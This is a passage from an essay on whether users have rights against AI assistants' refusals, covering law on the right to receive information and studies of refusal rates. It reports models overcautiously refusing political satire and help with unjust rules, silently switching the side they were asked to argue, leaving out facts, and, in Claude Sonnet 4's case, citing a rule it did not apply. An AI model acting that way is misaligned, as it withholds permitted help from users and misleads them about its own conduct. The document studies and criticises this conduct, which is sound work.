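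Their practical proposals are more modest than their talk of intervention. They want companies to keep a public register of changes to memory and model availability, let users control what carries over between conversations, and provide a way to challenge a limit. Someone who had spent months talking through the thoughts in request C could then learn why a new rule had cut those conversations off and contest it, though the company would not necessarily have to restore them.

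### A right not to use a chatbot

Protection from interference could also support a right not to be made to use chatbots. Such a right would matter to an employee whose manager insists on running every report through a chatbot, or to someone who can reach a government office only through one.

An argument for it could start from the right against mental interference that Douglas defends in *Protecting Minds* (2026). Douglas argues for this right partly on the grounds that some kinds of influence seem wrong, and that their wrongness is hard to explain without it. The argument also rests partly on self-ownership, since people who own themselves presumably own their minds. The right protects people against some actions that change their mental states through processes that don't respond to reasons. The clearest violations are physical changes to someone's brain without consent, but Douglas also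 includes some psychological techniques, such as subliminal images and loot boxes, the randomised rewards that keep people playing a computer game.

That argument supports a right to refuse chatbots only if chatbots change their users' minds in the relevant way, and if making someone use one does so without their consent. It is doubtful that chatbots in general change minds in this way. An assistant that explains a tax rule gives the user information to consider, much as a leaflet does. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* interprets the right as one to form attitudes in light of reasons, so it permits rational argument but objects to advertising and nudging that offer no reasons. By that standard, a chatbot that flatters its users or rewards them for coming back may well interfere with their minds, but one that gives a plain answer does not. The argument therefore supports a right to refuse manipulative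 chatbots better than a right to refuse all of them.

One could reply that people can't tell in advance which kind of chatbot they are using. An employee may reasonably not want to spend all day with a system whose influence is hard to notice. But this objection is to a risk of interference, so an employer could answer it by choosing a plainer product or showing that the risk is small.

An employee who would lose their job by refusing to use a chatbot has hardly consented to its influence. But employers and schools already make people sit through training videos and motivational speeches, which also persuade partly by repetition and charm. If requiring people to use a chatbot violates a right against mental interference, some of these requirements probably do too. Someone who wants a right to refuse chatbots could accept that, or could argue that a chatbot is worse because it adapts to each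 person and can continue indefinitely.

Ordinary labour law would be an easier way to protect employees who would rather not use a chatbot. According to the guide by UNESCO's national commissions, under the Recommendation, states should make neurotechnology at work strictly voluntary, with workers free to opt in and later opt out. A legislature could extend that rule to chatbots without first deciding whether chatbots interfere with anyone's mind.

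Sententia's two principles oppose both prohibition and compulsion, so they would support Bye and Kuhlmann's call for fewer obstacles for people who choose to use a chatbot, as well as a right to refuse one. The harder conflict is over design, because a warm manner and a long memory may help the users Bye and Kuhlmann have in mind but also give a chatbot more ways to influence someone without offering reasons. Bye and Kuhlmann reject products that exploit attachment for profit, so they would presumably accept some limits on these features. Companies could leave them off until a user asks for them, which would work for most adults but would be less reassuring if the user had turned them on during a crisis.

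## Do users have a right to an assistant's answers, and against whom?

A user who cannot show that a refusal interfered with their thinking may still be able to complain that it kept information from them. Freedom of expression protects people who read and listen as well as people who speak. Article 19(2) of the Covenant gives everyone the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds" through any medium and across borders. Article 10 of the European Convention covers receiving and imparting information and ideas "without interference by public authority", though it does not expressly include seeking them.

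The European Court of Human Rights interprets the right to receive information broadly. The right includes ideas that offend, shock or disturb, and it can extend to art and pure entertainment, so it can cover a satirical poem as well as a news report. *Speech without a Speaker* (Bassini, 2025) argues that it also covers text that no human wrote. The right belongs to the reader, so a government that limits what an AI model may write has to justify the limit to the people who would have read the result. *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (Aswad, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about the global standard and adds that people who share AI output as part of their own speech are also using their freedom to impart information.

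The European Court had not ruled on generative AI by December 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The nearest precedents concern blocked websites. In *Cengiz v. Turkey* (2015), the authorities had blocked all of YouTube to stop people reaching ten web pages. Law professors who used the site complained, and the Court held that the block violated their right to receive information, even though they were not its target. A year earlier, the Court had rejected a complaint by one of the same professors about two blocked music sites, because he could easily hear music elsewhere. By analogy, users would have a good case against a state that shut down a major assistant, but a weak one if it blocked a single answer they could find with a search engine.

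The right to receive information also depends on someone being willing to provide it. In *Leander v. Sweden* (1987), the European Court said that the right basically stops a government from keeping people from information that others are willing to give them. That description fits a user whose government forbids a willing developer to answer, but not a user whose developer would rather not answer.

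### When a state may limit the right

A state that limits this right must prove that it meets four conditions. For example, a government might want to stop assistants from spreading rumours about an epidemic.

The first condition is legality, which means the limit must be based on a law that is public and precise enough for people to know what it forbids. A ban on "harmful" answers about the epidemic would probably fail, because developers could only guess at its meaning and would tend to refuse too much. Turkey lost *Cengiz* on this condition, since its law did not authorise blocking a whole site.

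The limit must also serve a permitted aim. Article 19(3) of the Covenant lists the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and public morals. Article 10(2) of the European Convention has a longer list. Protecting public health is a permitted aim, but protecting the health minister from embarrassment is not.

A restriction can serve a useful purpose without being necessary. In its General comment No. 34, the UN Human Rights Committee expects a state to identify the precise threat and show that the expression is directly and immediately connected to it. A government would have to explain how the rumours endanger people and could not rely on a general worry about misinformation.

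Finally, the limit must be proportionate. The state must use the least restrictive means that would work, and the harm it prevents must outweigh what people lose. If a link to official advice would protect people well enough, the government may not order assistants to avoid the subject.

Many restrictions on assistants fit this right better than the absolute right in Article 18. A refusal withholds information, so nobody has to decide whether the conversation was thought or the assistant was part of the user's mind. The right also covers trivial requests, which a narrow definition of thought would leave out. Because the right is qualified, a court can accept that a ban on weapons instructions limits what people may learn and still uphold the ban.

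But this flexibility weakens users' protection. A judge who defers to the government may accept that satire threatens public order, and then a poet can lose even if the poem was never published.

### Listeners' rights in American law

No American court has accepted that an AI model has constitutional rights, so defenders of AI output rely mainly on the rights of the people who read it, although the First Amendment does not mention receiving information. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* that companies may have a right to speak through their models, but that users' rights to listen and to speak are probably more important. They gave the example of a law against AI output that criticises the government or discusses abortion, gender identity or climate change, which would keep users from arguments that could affect their political and moral decisions.

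The Supreme Court has sometimes protected listeners when the speaker had doubtful rights or none. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law under which the post office delivered foreign communist propaganda only if the addressee asked for it. The senders were foreign governments. As Dobson Santiago points out in *The Listener's First Amendment*, Justice Brennan explained that the senders' doubtful claims didn't matter because the addressees were relying on their own rights.

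Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, also argues that restrictions on AI can raise serious constitutional problems if they affect human listeners. Sunstein has drawn on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the government refused a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. The Court accepted that the refusal affected the academics' right to hear him, but ruled for the government because it had given a reason that was legitimate on its face. The Court did not weigh that reason against the academics' interest. *Mandel* therefore shows that listeners can have rights of their own, but it is a poor example of those rights protecting them.

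How much protection users would get depends on the kind of restriction, and Sunstein distinguishes three. A ban on output that criticises the party in power would discriminate by viewpoint, and courts would presume it unconstitutional. A ban on all discussion of elections would restrict a subject without taking sides, but it would still have to pass a very strict test. A rule against using assistants in university exams would apply regardless of content, so it would be much easier to defend.

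All of this assumes that an assistant's output is speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls the listener argument perhaps the most compelling one for protection, but objects that a sound, such as a tree falling, does not become speech because someone hears it. On this view, someone must have intended to communicate. Salib's *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024) denies that AI output qualifies, and warns that the opposite view could have dire consequences for lawmakers trying to regulate dangerous systems.

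Dobson Santiago would ask instead whether the words carried meaning for the person who read them. This question seems better suited to a user's claim, since someone who learns from an explanation of tax law has the same interest in it whether a person or a machine wrote it. But almost everything a chatbot does consists of words, so the right could override every safety rule for chatbots. Dobson Santiago would exclude a system's functional design from protection, while conceding that design and output are often the same thing. For example, a rule against building a chatbot that flatters lonely teenagers is very close to a rule against the flattery itself.

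The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide. The company argued that its users had a right to receive what its chatbots wrote, and compared the chatbots to video game characters and to other people on social media (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let the company invoke its users' rights. But she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, and said the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

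Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, writes that Conway accepted neither of the company's main arguments, but he omits her recognition that users may have a right to receive speech. She did not decide whether a chatbot produces speech, so both sides can find some support in the ruling.

Conway relied partly on Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media. Barrett wondered whether a platform still makes an expressive choice if it leaves decisions about content to an AI model. Calvert, writing for AEI, a Washington think tank, finds this odd. Barrett's question was about a company's editorial judgment, while the issue in *Garcia* was what users had a right to receive. The criticism is fair, although a judge who thinks speech requires a speaker would still want to know who made the choice.

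Later cases have not settled the matter. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University disputes OpenAI's reliance on the First Amendment. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued in federal court in Colorado in 2026, arguing that Grok's outputs are protected speech. In each of these cases, a company invoked free speech to resist liability or regulation. No user has yet sued over an answer they wanted and didn't get.

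### Can the right to information justify regulation?

A strong right to information might help or hurt users, depending on what it requires of the state. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, imagines two governments. One orders companies to stop their chatbots from giving weapons instructions, generating dangerous conspiracy theories or encouraging self-harm. The other thinks popular chatbots have a liberal bias and requires them to present diverse political viewpoints. People in both countries can still ask whatever they like, but the government has affected the answers they get.

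Brown takes up the philosopher Rubén Marciel's account, which bases a right to information on two of citizens' interests. Citizens need to be well informed to advance their own political views competently, and they need their fellow citizens to be well informed so that others do not support harmful or unjust policies. One can read the resulting right in two ways.

On the first reading, governments should mostly leave providers alone, because competition among them informs people best. A law against critical or controversial AI output would therefore violate the right. Brown places Volokh and colleagues' argument under this reading.

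On the second reading, an unregulated market will not produce an informed public, so the state has to act. It might fund public media or require private media to present different views fairly. Brown observes that this reading could justify many rules for chatbots, some of them conflicting. A state might forbid chatbots to generate misinformation, force them to answer questions on controversial topics, or make them give contrasting answers to the same question.

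Brown does not choose between the readings, and the choice depends partly on facts about markets and governments that a theory of rights can't establish. A refused user could get an answer only under the second reading. The student in request A, who wants the strongest case for a repugnant view, would benefit from a duty to answer controversial questions. But a government that could impose this duty would also decide which questions are controversial and what counts as a fair answer, and it could use the same power to make assistants repeat its own position.

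European law gives the second reading some support. The European Court calls the state the ultimate guarantor of pluralism, and has required states to ensure that public broadcasting offers accurate information and a range of opinion. Bassini notes, however, that the Court has not recognised a general right to accurate information, let alone applied one to AI. Both readings are also limited because they are based on citizens' political interests, so they cover an argument about immigration better than request C, where a person wants to talk through thoughts of suicide.

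### Orders, pressure and company policy

The same refusal can have three different origins, and the user's legal position depends on which it is.

If a state orders the refusal, the right to receive information applies directly, and the state has to meet the four conditions. xAI, for example, has sued to block a 2026 Minnesota law against "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude images of real people. Techdirt condemns such tools but argues that the law is far too broad. Companies usually bring these challenges because they have more money and more at stake than any single user.

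A user in another country is harder to protect. Suppose a ruler's laws make a developer refuse the satirical poem in request B, and the developer applies the refusal worldwide because one policy is simpler. Human rights treaties generally bind a state only towards people within its jurisdiction. A user abroad may therefore have no claim against the ruler's state, and their own government has not restricted anything.

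A state can also pressure a company without passing a law. An official might telephone a developer and mention an investigation. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. Officials may still try to persuade companies to do so. Such coercion should fail the legality requirement of the international test, because no law authorises it.

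It can be difficult to prove that the government, rather than a company, is responsible for a restriction. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued federal officials who had urged platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court rejected the case because the plaintiffs had not shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were likely to cause them future harm. It also held that people cannot sue merely because they want to read what others have posted. They need a concrete, specific connection to the speaker, as the academics who invited Mandel had.

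A user who asks an assistant a question has a closer connection to the missing answer than a casual reader has to a stranger's post. But the user will seldom know why the assistant refused. A developer that wants to avoid trouble may also change its rules before any official contacts it, which leaves no official act to challenge.

The remaining refusals come from company policy alone. Neither the First Amendment nor the Covenant binds a private developer, so the user has to look for a duty of the state or a standard that applies to the company.

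### What states and companies should do

States have duties both to protect expression and not to restrict it. ECNL's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (2025) derives both from Article 19 of the Covenant. In *Khurshid Mustafa and Tarzibachi v. Sweden* (2008), a private landlord evicted a family of Iraqi origin for refusing to take down a satellite dish that received television in Arabic and Farsi. The European Court held Sweden responsible because its courts had upheld the eviction without giving enough weight to the family's interest in receiving the broadcasts.

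This is the most promising precedent for users, but the landlord had come between the family and a willing broadcaster, whereas a developer that refuses to answer is itself the source. *Appleby v. United Kingdom* (2003) is closer in one respect, because the campaigners in that case wanted to use something a company owned. They had asked to collect signatures in a private shopping centre, and the owner refused. The Court found no violation, since they could campaign elsewhere. It left open whether a state must step in when an owner's refusal prevents any effective exercise of the right. An assistant's refusal will rarely do that as long as users can turn to other assistants, search engines and books.

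The Council of Europe's guidance goes further than the case law. It warns that disproportionate filters and guardrails can become censorship, and that training a model to follow such limits can unjustifiably interfere with freedom of expression. It highlights the risk that a few dominant companies might decide these matters by themselves. It recommends that states require assessments of how AI systems affect expression, and check safety measures for excessive restriction before companies introduce them. But it also criticises moderation that is too weak. The guidance comes from an expert committee of governments and is not binding.

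The main standard for companies is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011. Under the Principles, states must protect people from abuses by companies, companies should respect human rights, and victims should have a remedy. A company should look for the harm its business may do to people's rights, prevent or reduce it, and help remedy it. The Principles create no new legal obligations for companies.

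Aswad concludes that providers of general-purpose AI should respect users' freedom of expression under standards like these. Limiting the standards to general-purpose services makes sense, because they are more plausible for a service that invites people to ask about anything. If an airline told its assistant not to discuss the weather, hardly anyone would call that a human rights problem, even though the rule would fail a literal reading of the test of permitted aims because it does not protect health, security or anybody's rights.

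The Future of Free Speech's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2023) used Article 19 as a benchmark for chatbot policies, while accepting that it does not apply directly to private companies. Calvet-Bademunt's later study turned the conditions for limiting expression into criteria that companies can use to check their own rules. It compared eight leading providers' disinformation rules as of January 2026 and found vague prohibitions, unclear explanations of the harm and little discussion of less restrictive alternatives. A government would probably lose in court if its law had these faults, whereas a company faces criticism.

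### The company's own right to speak

In the United States, the First Amendment would be a further obstacle to a government that wanted to force companies to answer. Florida and Texas accused large social media platforms of discriminating against conservatives and passed laws limiting how they could moderate posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court sent the cases over both laws back to the lower courts for fuller analysis, but Justice Kagan's majority opinion explained that platforms make expressive choices when they apply their own standards to decide what to display and how. The First Amendment protects those choices, as it protects a newspaper that declines to print a politician's reply.

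Brown thinks the same reasoning arguably covers an AI company's decision to stop its chatbot from producing certain speech. If so, the company's right overrides the user's. A law that required a developer's chatbot to argue for a repugnant view would force the developer to produce speech it had chosen to withhold, and the student's wish to read the result would probably not save the law.

Barthold (2026), who litigates for NetChoice, the trade group behind the *Moody* case, argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that a company's right to control its model supports the user's right to receive output. That is true when the government wants to block answers the assistant would otherwise give, but when the company itself refuses to answer, its right to control the model works against the user.

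Some refusals may not be expression. In American law, conduct usually counts as expressive only if someone means to convey a message and an audience would be likely to understand it. Brown suggests that users may see no particular message in a guardrail that keeps a conversation from becoming too sexual. An accidental refusal is even less likely to qualify, since nobody at the company chose it. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said at a panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) that some of what developers do to create chatbots is expressive but a lot of it is not.

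Schneier objects that companies call their output speech when a state wants to regulate it, but blame the machine or the user when that output does harm. This is a good reason to examine what a company actually chose. But the objection is weaker against a company's claim that it may refuse to answer than against its claim that every answer is its own speech, because people at the company wrote the policy against answering, while nobody there reads an answer before the user does.

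Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which criticizes the ruling, reports that a federal court in San Jose treated blocking speech as protected and recommending it as unprotected. In 2024, another court had reached the opposite conclusion about recommendations, holding that TikTok speaks when it selects videos for its users. If courts extended the San Jose approach to assistants, companies could find refusals easier to defend than answers, which would give them another reason to refuse.

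Companies have freedom of expression in Europe too, but a state may limit it under the same four conditions. A European law that required the company behind a dominant assistant to explain the assistant's refusals, or even to have it cover a range of political views, would therefore be more likely to survive a legal challenge than a similar American law. The state would still have to show why it needed to control the content of a private company's product.

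### What a refused user can claim today

When a private company's assistant refuses to answer a question, the user currently has almost no legal right to the answer. In the United States, the First Amendment gives the user no claim against the company, and it may protect the company from a law that would create one. In Europe, users cannot take a private developer to the European Court of Human Rights, because only states can violate the Convention. They could complain that their state failed to protect them, but they would have to explain why other sources were not enough.

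National law in Europe offers users a little more. Bassini reports that some users have relied on freedom of expression against social media platforms in national courts, with inconsistent results. Article 14(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to consider users' fundamental rights when they enforce their terms. It is unclear how much this helps users of an assistant, because the Act was designed for services that carry other people's content, and Bassini doubts that companies whose models generate new content qualify.

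The user may have other grounds for complaint that don't depend on a right to information. If an assistant refuses people because of their religion or ethnic origin, discrimination law may apply. If a company sells a subscription by advertising a function and then withdraws it, the user may have a complaint under contract or consumer law, though the terms of service usually reserve the company's right to make changes. Neither ground helps someone who only disagrees with a rule that applies to everyone.

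The Council of Europe wants states to offer better remedies when an AI system unduly restricts expression. It wants users to be able to get a meaningful explanation, download their data and past conversations, and find an alternative service, possibly a publicly funded one. It also wants regulators to be able to suspend a product until its provider corrects the problem. These measures would do a lot to help a writer move two years of drafts to another assistant, but none would require the first assistant to answer.

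## What do assistants refuse in practice?

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) comes closest to testing request B, for a satirical poem about a ruler. The Board is a group of independent experts who rule on what people may post on Meta's Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In March 2026, it asked ten AI models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI to write satirical poems and protest flyers criticising the governments and leaders of ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively punish such criticism, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no laws against it or hardly ever enforce them. On average, the models refused 34 percent of the requests about the restrictive places and 14 percent of those about the permissive ones.

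The Board wrote its requests in English and sent them from an Australian internet address, so the restrictive laws did not apply to the person asking. Gemini 3 Pro still declined to write a flyer about the King of Thailand, citing lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult the monarch.

The averages hide large differences between models. Eight of the ten refused at these rates:

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
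|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 3 Flash wrote everything, while Gemini 3 Pro refused almost a third of the requests about restrictive places. Google makes both models, so a single company policy is unlikely to explain the gap. The models did not simply follow local law either. Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer the Board requested about President Erdoğan of Turkey by name. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, even though it protects free speech well. GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter of the requests in both groups, which looks more like a general reluctance to write political material than a response to local law.

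The models' explanations for their refusals were unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes said that it did not write protest material about any political leader, yet it wrote all five flyers the Board requested about Donald Trump and all five about Charles III. This made the refusal misleading rather than bare, because a user who had asked only about Xi Jinping would probably have believed that the rule existed.

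The Board could not determine what caused the gap. It lists biases in the training data, side effects of safety training and deliberate restrictions as possible causes, several of which may operate at once. Suzor, a Board member, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checks by the companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship.

Other research suggests that training data is a plausible cause. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 finding that even Western models avoid topics banned in China when people ask in Simplified Chinese, the script of the mainland, but not when they ask in Traditional Chinese. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* describes a similar finding by scholars at American universities that text influenced by foreign governments can affect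 American models trained on it. A model could therefore pick up a government's taboos without anyone at the company intending it. But both findings concern languages other than English, and the Board asked only in English. It also chose just ten places, which makes it hard to separate the effect of speech laws from other differences between places such as Saudi Arabia and Chile.

The gap appeared only for some kinds of request. When the Board asked for yes-or-no opinions about governments and leaders, the models declined 41 percent of the time for both groups. They declined more than 90 percent of requests to justify violence against the authorities or to depict it in satire, with little difference between the groups.

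When the models did give opinions, they were more likely to answer that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive governments. Risk came up in the accompanying reasoning for 133 of 232 such answers. The danger of protesting in Riyadh is a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show that Saudis have nothing to protest about.

### Rules that do not deserve obedience

A ban on mocking the king is an extreme case of an unjust rule. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested whether models help people get around bad rules of many kinds, including those of landlords, schools, employers and homeowners' associations. They used an AI model to write 1,290 requests for help with breaking a rule. In most of these requests, the rule was defective in one of four ways:

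- whoever imposed it had no authority to do so;
- its content was unjust, absurd or obsolete;
- someone was applying it unfairly, for example retroactively;
- the rule was sound, but the user had a compelling reason to break it.

In the remaining requests, which served as a control, the rule was fair and the user had no good excuse.

Pattison and his co-authors sent the requests to 18 model versions from seven families. The models failed to help in 75.4 percent of the cases with a defective rule and 95.8 percent of the control cases, so the fairness of the rule made some difference. They helped most often when the authority was illegitimate, but still only about a third of the time.

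The headline figure includes more than outright refusals. A response counted as help only if it gave practical advice on evading the rule, so if a tenant asked how to get around a discriminatory policy and received an excellent letter of complaint, that would count as a refusal. The standard is strict, but it does measure whether users got what they asked for.

Some refusals had another justification. An automated check found that more than half of the defective-rule cases called for information that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to defeat a security system. In the other cases, models still failed to help 59.6 percent of the time.

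In 57.5 percent of the defective-rule cases, the model discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed, but it often refused anyway. Pattison and colleagues conclude that models can reason about a rule's legitimacy but that this reasoning seldom affects what they do. A more charitable explanation is that a real assistant gets only the user's account, and a tenant who calls a policy discriminatory may be leaving something out. The researchers had removed every case in which a reasonable person could defend the rule, so the facts in each request settled the matter. In real use, some reluctance is sensible, at least where somebody else would suffer if the user's story were false.

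A model with a low refusal rate may still distinguish poorly between fair and defective rules. Grok 4 helped with 58 percent of the defective-rule cases, while no version of GPT-5.4 helped with more than 11 percent. But Grok 4 also helped with a third of the control cases, where the rule was fair. Claude and Gemini were best at distinguishing fair rules from defective ones, although neither did it well.

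Pattison and colleagues also worry that people will share less advice in public. Someone who works out how to deal with an absurd housing rule may post the answer on a forum, where others can find it for years. If people take such questions to private conversations with assistants, the forums stop growing, and the assistants may not replace what is lost. The experiment did not test this prediction, but if it is right, even people who never use an assistant would lose out.

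### Fewer refusals than in 2024

Chatbots have become less likely to refuse controversial political questions. In early 2024, The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, gave six chatbots 268 prompts on lawful but contentious subjects, such as transgender athletes in women's sports and the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. According to a summary by FIRE, an American free speech organisation, the chatbots refused more than 40 percent of the prompts, and often would argue for one side of a question but not the other. At about the same time, Google apologised after Gemini refused to produce images of white people, even historical figures, according to TIME. When the think tank repeated its test in 2025, the chatbots refused about 25 percent of the prompts.

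The Future of Free Speech ran a larger round between 26 August and 10 September 2025, giving eight models the same 64 prompts. Grok 4 answered all of them. Meta's and Mistral's models answered 95 percent, Google's 91 percent, OpenAI's and DeepSeek's 80 percent, Anthropic's 73 percent and Alibaba's 53 percent. In 2024, Google's model had answered 46 percent, Anthropic's 36 percent and OpenAI's 71 percent. The researchers added prompts between the rounds, so these comparisons are not exact, but the added prompts probably don't explain gains as large as Google's and Anthropic's.

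Whether models answered depended heavily on what the user wanted to do with the answer. The American and European models answered every prompt that asked for the arguments people give for a position, while the two Chinese models refused only on subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre and the treatment of the Uyghurs. When prompts asked for a Facebook post promoting the position, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 58 percent of the posts, up from none for Anthropic's model in 2024, and GPT-5 wrote 68 percent.

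The student in request A, who wants the strongest case for a repugnant view, is asking for arguments, not a post. By late 2025, most leading models would probably have helped the student if many people openly defended the view. The test does not cover views that almost everyone rejects, because the researchers chose questions still under active public debate.

### Answers that are not what the user asked for

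A model can respond to every request without doing what was asked. *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools* (Greene and Shapiro, 2025) used news headlines to generate opinion questions, then asked models to answer yes, to answer no, and to write social media posts for each side. The models never refused outright. But when asked for posts answering no, GPT and DeepSeek each wrote posts answering yes 22 percent of the time. The reverse happened 11 percent of the time for GPT and 13 percent for DeepSeek.

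The models switched sides on different subjects. GPT often failed to produce posts arguing against principles of free speech, so it restricted users' speech in defence of free speech. DeepSeek resisted writing posts that claimed China was destabilising the Middle East. Another AI model, GPT-4o, classified which side each post took, so some of the apparent switches may be errors. Users would at least notice when a post argued for the wrong side.

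Omissions are much harder to notice than refusals. Noels and his co-authors asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures, using up to six languages for each model. Only 3.3 percent of the more than 156,000 responses were refusals. To find omissions, they recorded which crimes, human rights abuses and achievements each description mentioned. If at least 80 percent of the models mentioned something about a person, the researchers counted its absence from another model's description as "soft censorship".

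By this measure, GPT-4o left out at least one widely reported crime for 9 percent of the relevant figures from developed countries outside the United States. Wenxiaoyan, an assistant from the Chinese company Baidu, rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out things that other models mentioned about them. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more often when the figure was Chinese. When asked about Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, DeepSeek said only that it could not answer. A reader who knows nothing about Liu is more likely to suspect that information is missing after that refusal than after reading a biography that leaves out his imprisonment.

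The measure of omission has serious weaknesses, as Noels and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the 14 models are Western, so the consensus is largely Western, and a model that differs from it may appear to be censoring information. Models that write short answers also omit more information of every kind. And the models agreed on a crime for only 9 of the 57 Chinese-born figures, so the results for China rest on very few people. The study shows that omissions happen and vary between models, but it cannot give a reliable rate for any one model.

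### What users think of refusals

Users dislike refusals, and they seem to dislike refusals on ethical grounds more than those on technical grounds. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people type a request, see answers from two models and choose the better one. Ordinary answers won 36 percent of the time, and many comparisons ended in ties. Ethical refusals won only 8 percent of the time, while technical refusals, such as those citing no access to live data, won 16 percent.

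Users did not penalize answers with an ethical warning in the same way. When the model expressed a concern but still attempted the task, it won 38 percent of the time, about as often as when it expressed no concern. This is encouraging for the newer approach of giving partial answers. Users were also more tolerant of longer refusals that addressed the particular request, and of refusals of clearly sensitive prompts, such as those involving illegal activity.

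These votes are evidence of what people like, not of what a company should do. Somebody who asks for instructions for a weapon will prefer the model that provides them. The person best placed to object to an answer may be a third party it would harm, who doesn't get a vote. But companies want their models to do well in such comparisons, so they have a commercial reason to refuse less.

Refusals also affect which companies' assistants people choose. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025), a London School of Economics study, used data from the same website to model how people choose between assistants. Commercial models gave better answers than open-source ones but refused more often, so weaker open-source models could compete for the riskier requests. Kireyev and Vitorino argue that if a government made every model follow the same rules, the commercial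 models could gain an even larger share of the market. A uniform rule might therefore leave users with more refusals and fewer alternatives when an assistant refuses.

### What companies say they want

The leading developers all say they want to avoid needless refusals. OpenAI's Model Spec treats intellectual freedom as a goal and says its models should help people explore controversial ideas. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says it should respect people's right to make their own choices, and that overcaution is harmful rather than a safe default. xAI says it aims to "maximize" user control. In 2025, it was the only one of the eight companies in The Future of Free Speech's study without specific rules on hate speech or disinformation.

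OpenAI's commitment is mainly about ideas, so it applies most directly to requests A and B. Anthropic's is more about how people run their own lives, so it is more relevant to request C, from someone who wants to talk through thoughts of suicide. Neither commitment would support answering request D, for instructions for a biological weapon, because both companies prohibit that.

Outside tests do not always match the refusal rates companies report. According to The Future of Free Speech, Meta said that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 percent of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7 percent for an earlier model. But Llama 4 Maverick refused 30 percent of the Oversight Board's requests for criticism of restrictive governments. Both figures can be right, because a company may test its model on American controversies but not on requests such as a flyer about the King of Cambodia.

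Claude Sonnet 4 came out in 2025, before Anthropic published its current constitution, so the Board's results are not a fair test of that constitution. The newer Claude models that Pattison and colleagues tested were among the best at telling fair rules from unfair ones, but one experiment cannot establish that the constitution was the reason.

Usage policies are much vaguer than these statements of aims. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *AI chatbots refuse to produce 'controversial' output* (2024) quotes a Google rule against content that "promotes or encourages hatred", which could cover much political argument. The 2025 study found that Mistral was the only company to say precisely which groups its hate speech rule protects. DeepSeek prohibited content that was merely "offensive" or "vulgar". Users can learn little from such policies about which requests the assistant will refuse, because that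 depends much more on how the company trained the model.

The Oversight Board wants companies to publish how they respond to government demands and to tell users when a law or government pressure has affected an answer. OpenAI already instructs its models to tell users when they leave something out because the law requires it. But the Board's results suggest that companies should not rely on a model to explain its refusals, because it may cite a rule that doesn't exist. Notices that companies write and attach themselves would be more trustworthy, at least for restrictions they know about.

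### What a refusal rate leaves out

Refusal rates depend heavily on the prompts. In Pasch's data, where ordinary visitors wrote the prompts, fewer than 3 percent of responses were ethical refusals. In *Blind Refusal*, where every prompt asked for help with breaking a rule, about three-quarters of responses counted as refusals. The lower figure is a better guide to how often people run into a refusal, and the higher one to how often assistants refuse people who want help breaking a rule, but neither is the true rate for AI assistants.

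How researchers reach the model also matters. Most of these tests used an API, the interface software developers use to send requests to a model, rather than the website or app most people use. In October 2025, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT through both the API and the website (*Dual Standards*, 2026). GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated the website's answer more restricted in 18 percent of the pairs for each product, and the API's answer more restricted in 9 percent of the pairs for Gemini and 13 percent for ChatGPT.

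The size of the gap depends on who judges it. Claude Haiku, a second AI judge, rated ChatGPT's website as more restricted in 78 percent of the pairs, while the human raters did so in 3 percent. Because the judges disagreed so much, the comparison is only weak evidence that ordinary users face more restrictions than developers. The Future of Free Speech ran a smaller check, with 12 prompts on each model, and found no significant difference. Still, Lipphardt and colleagues are right that researchers should say which interface they used.

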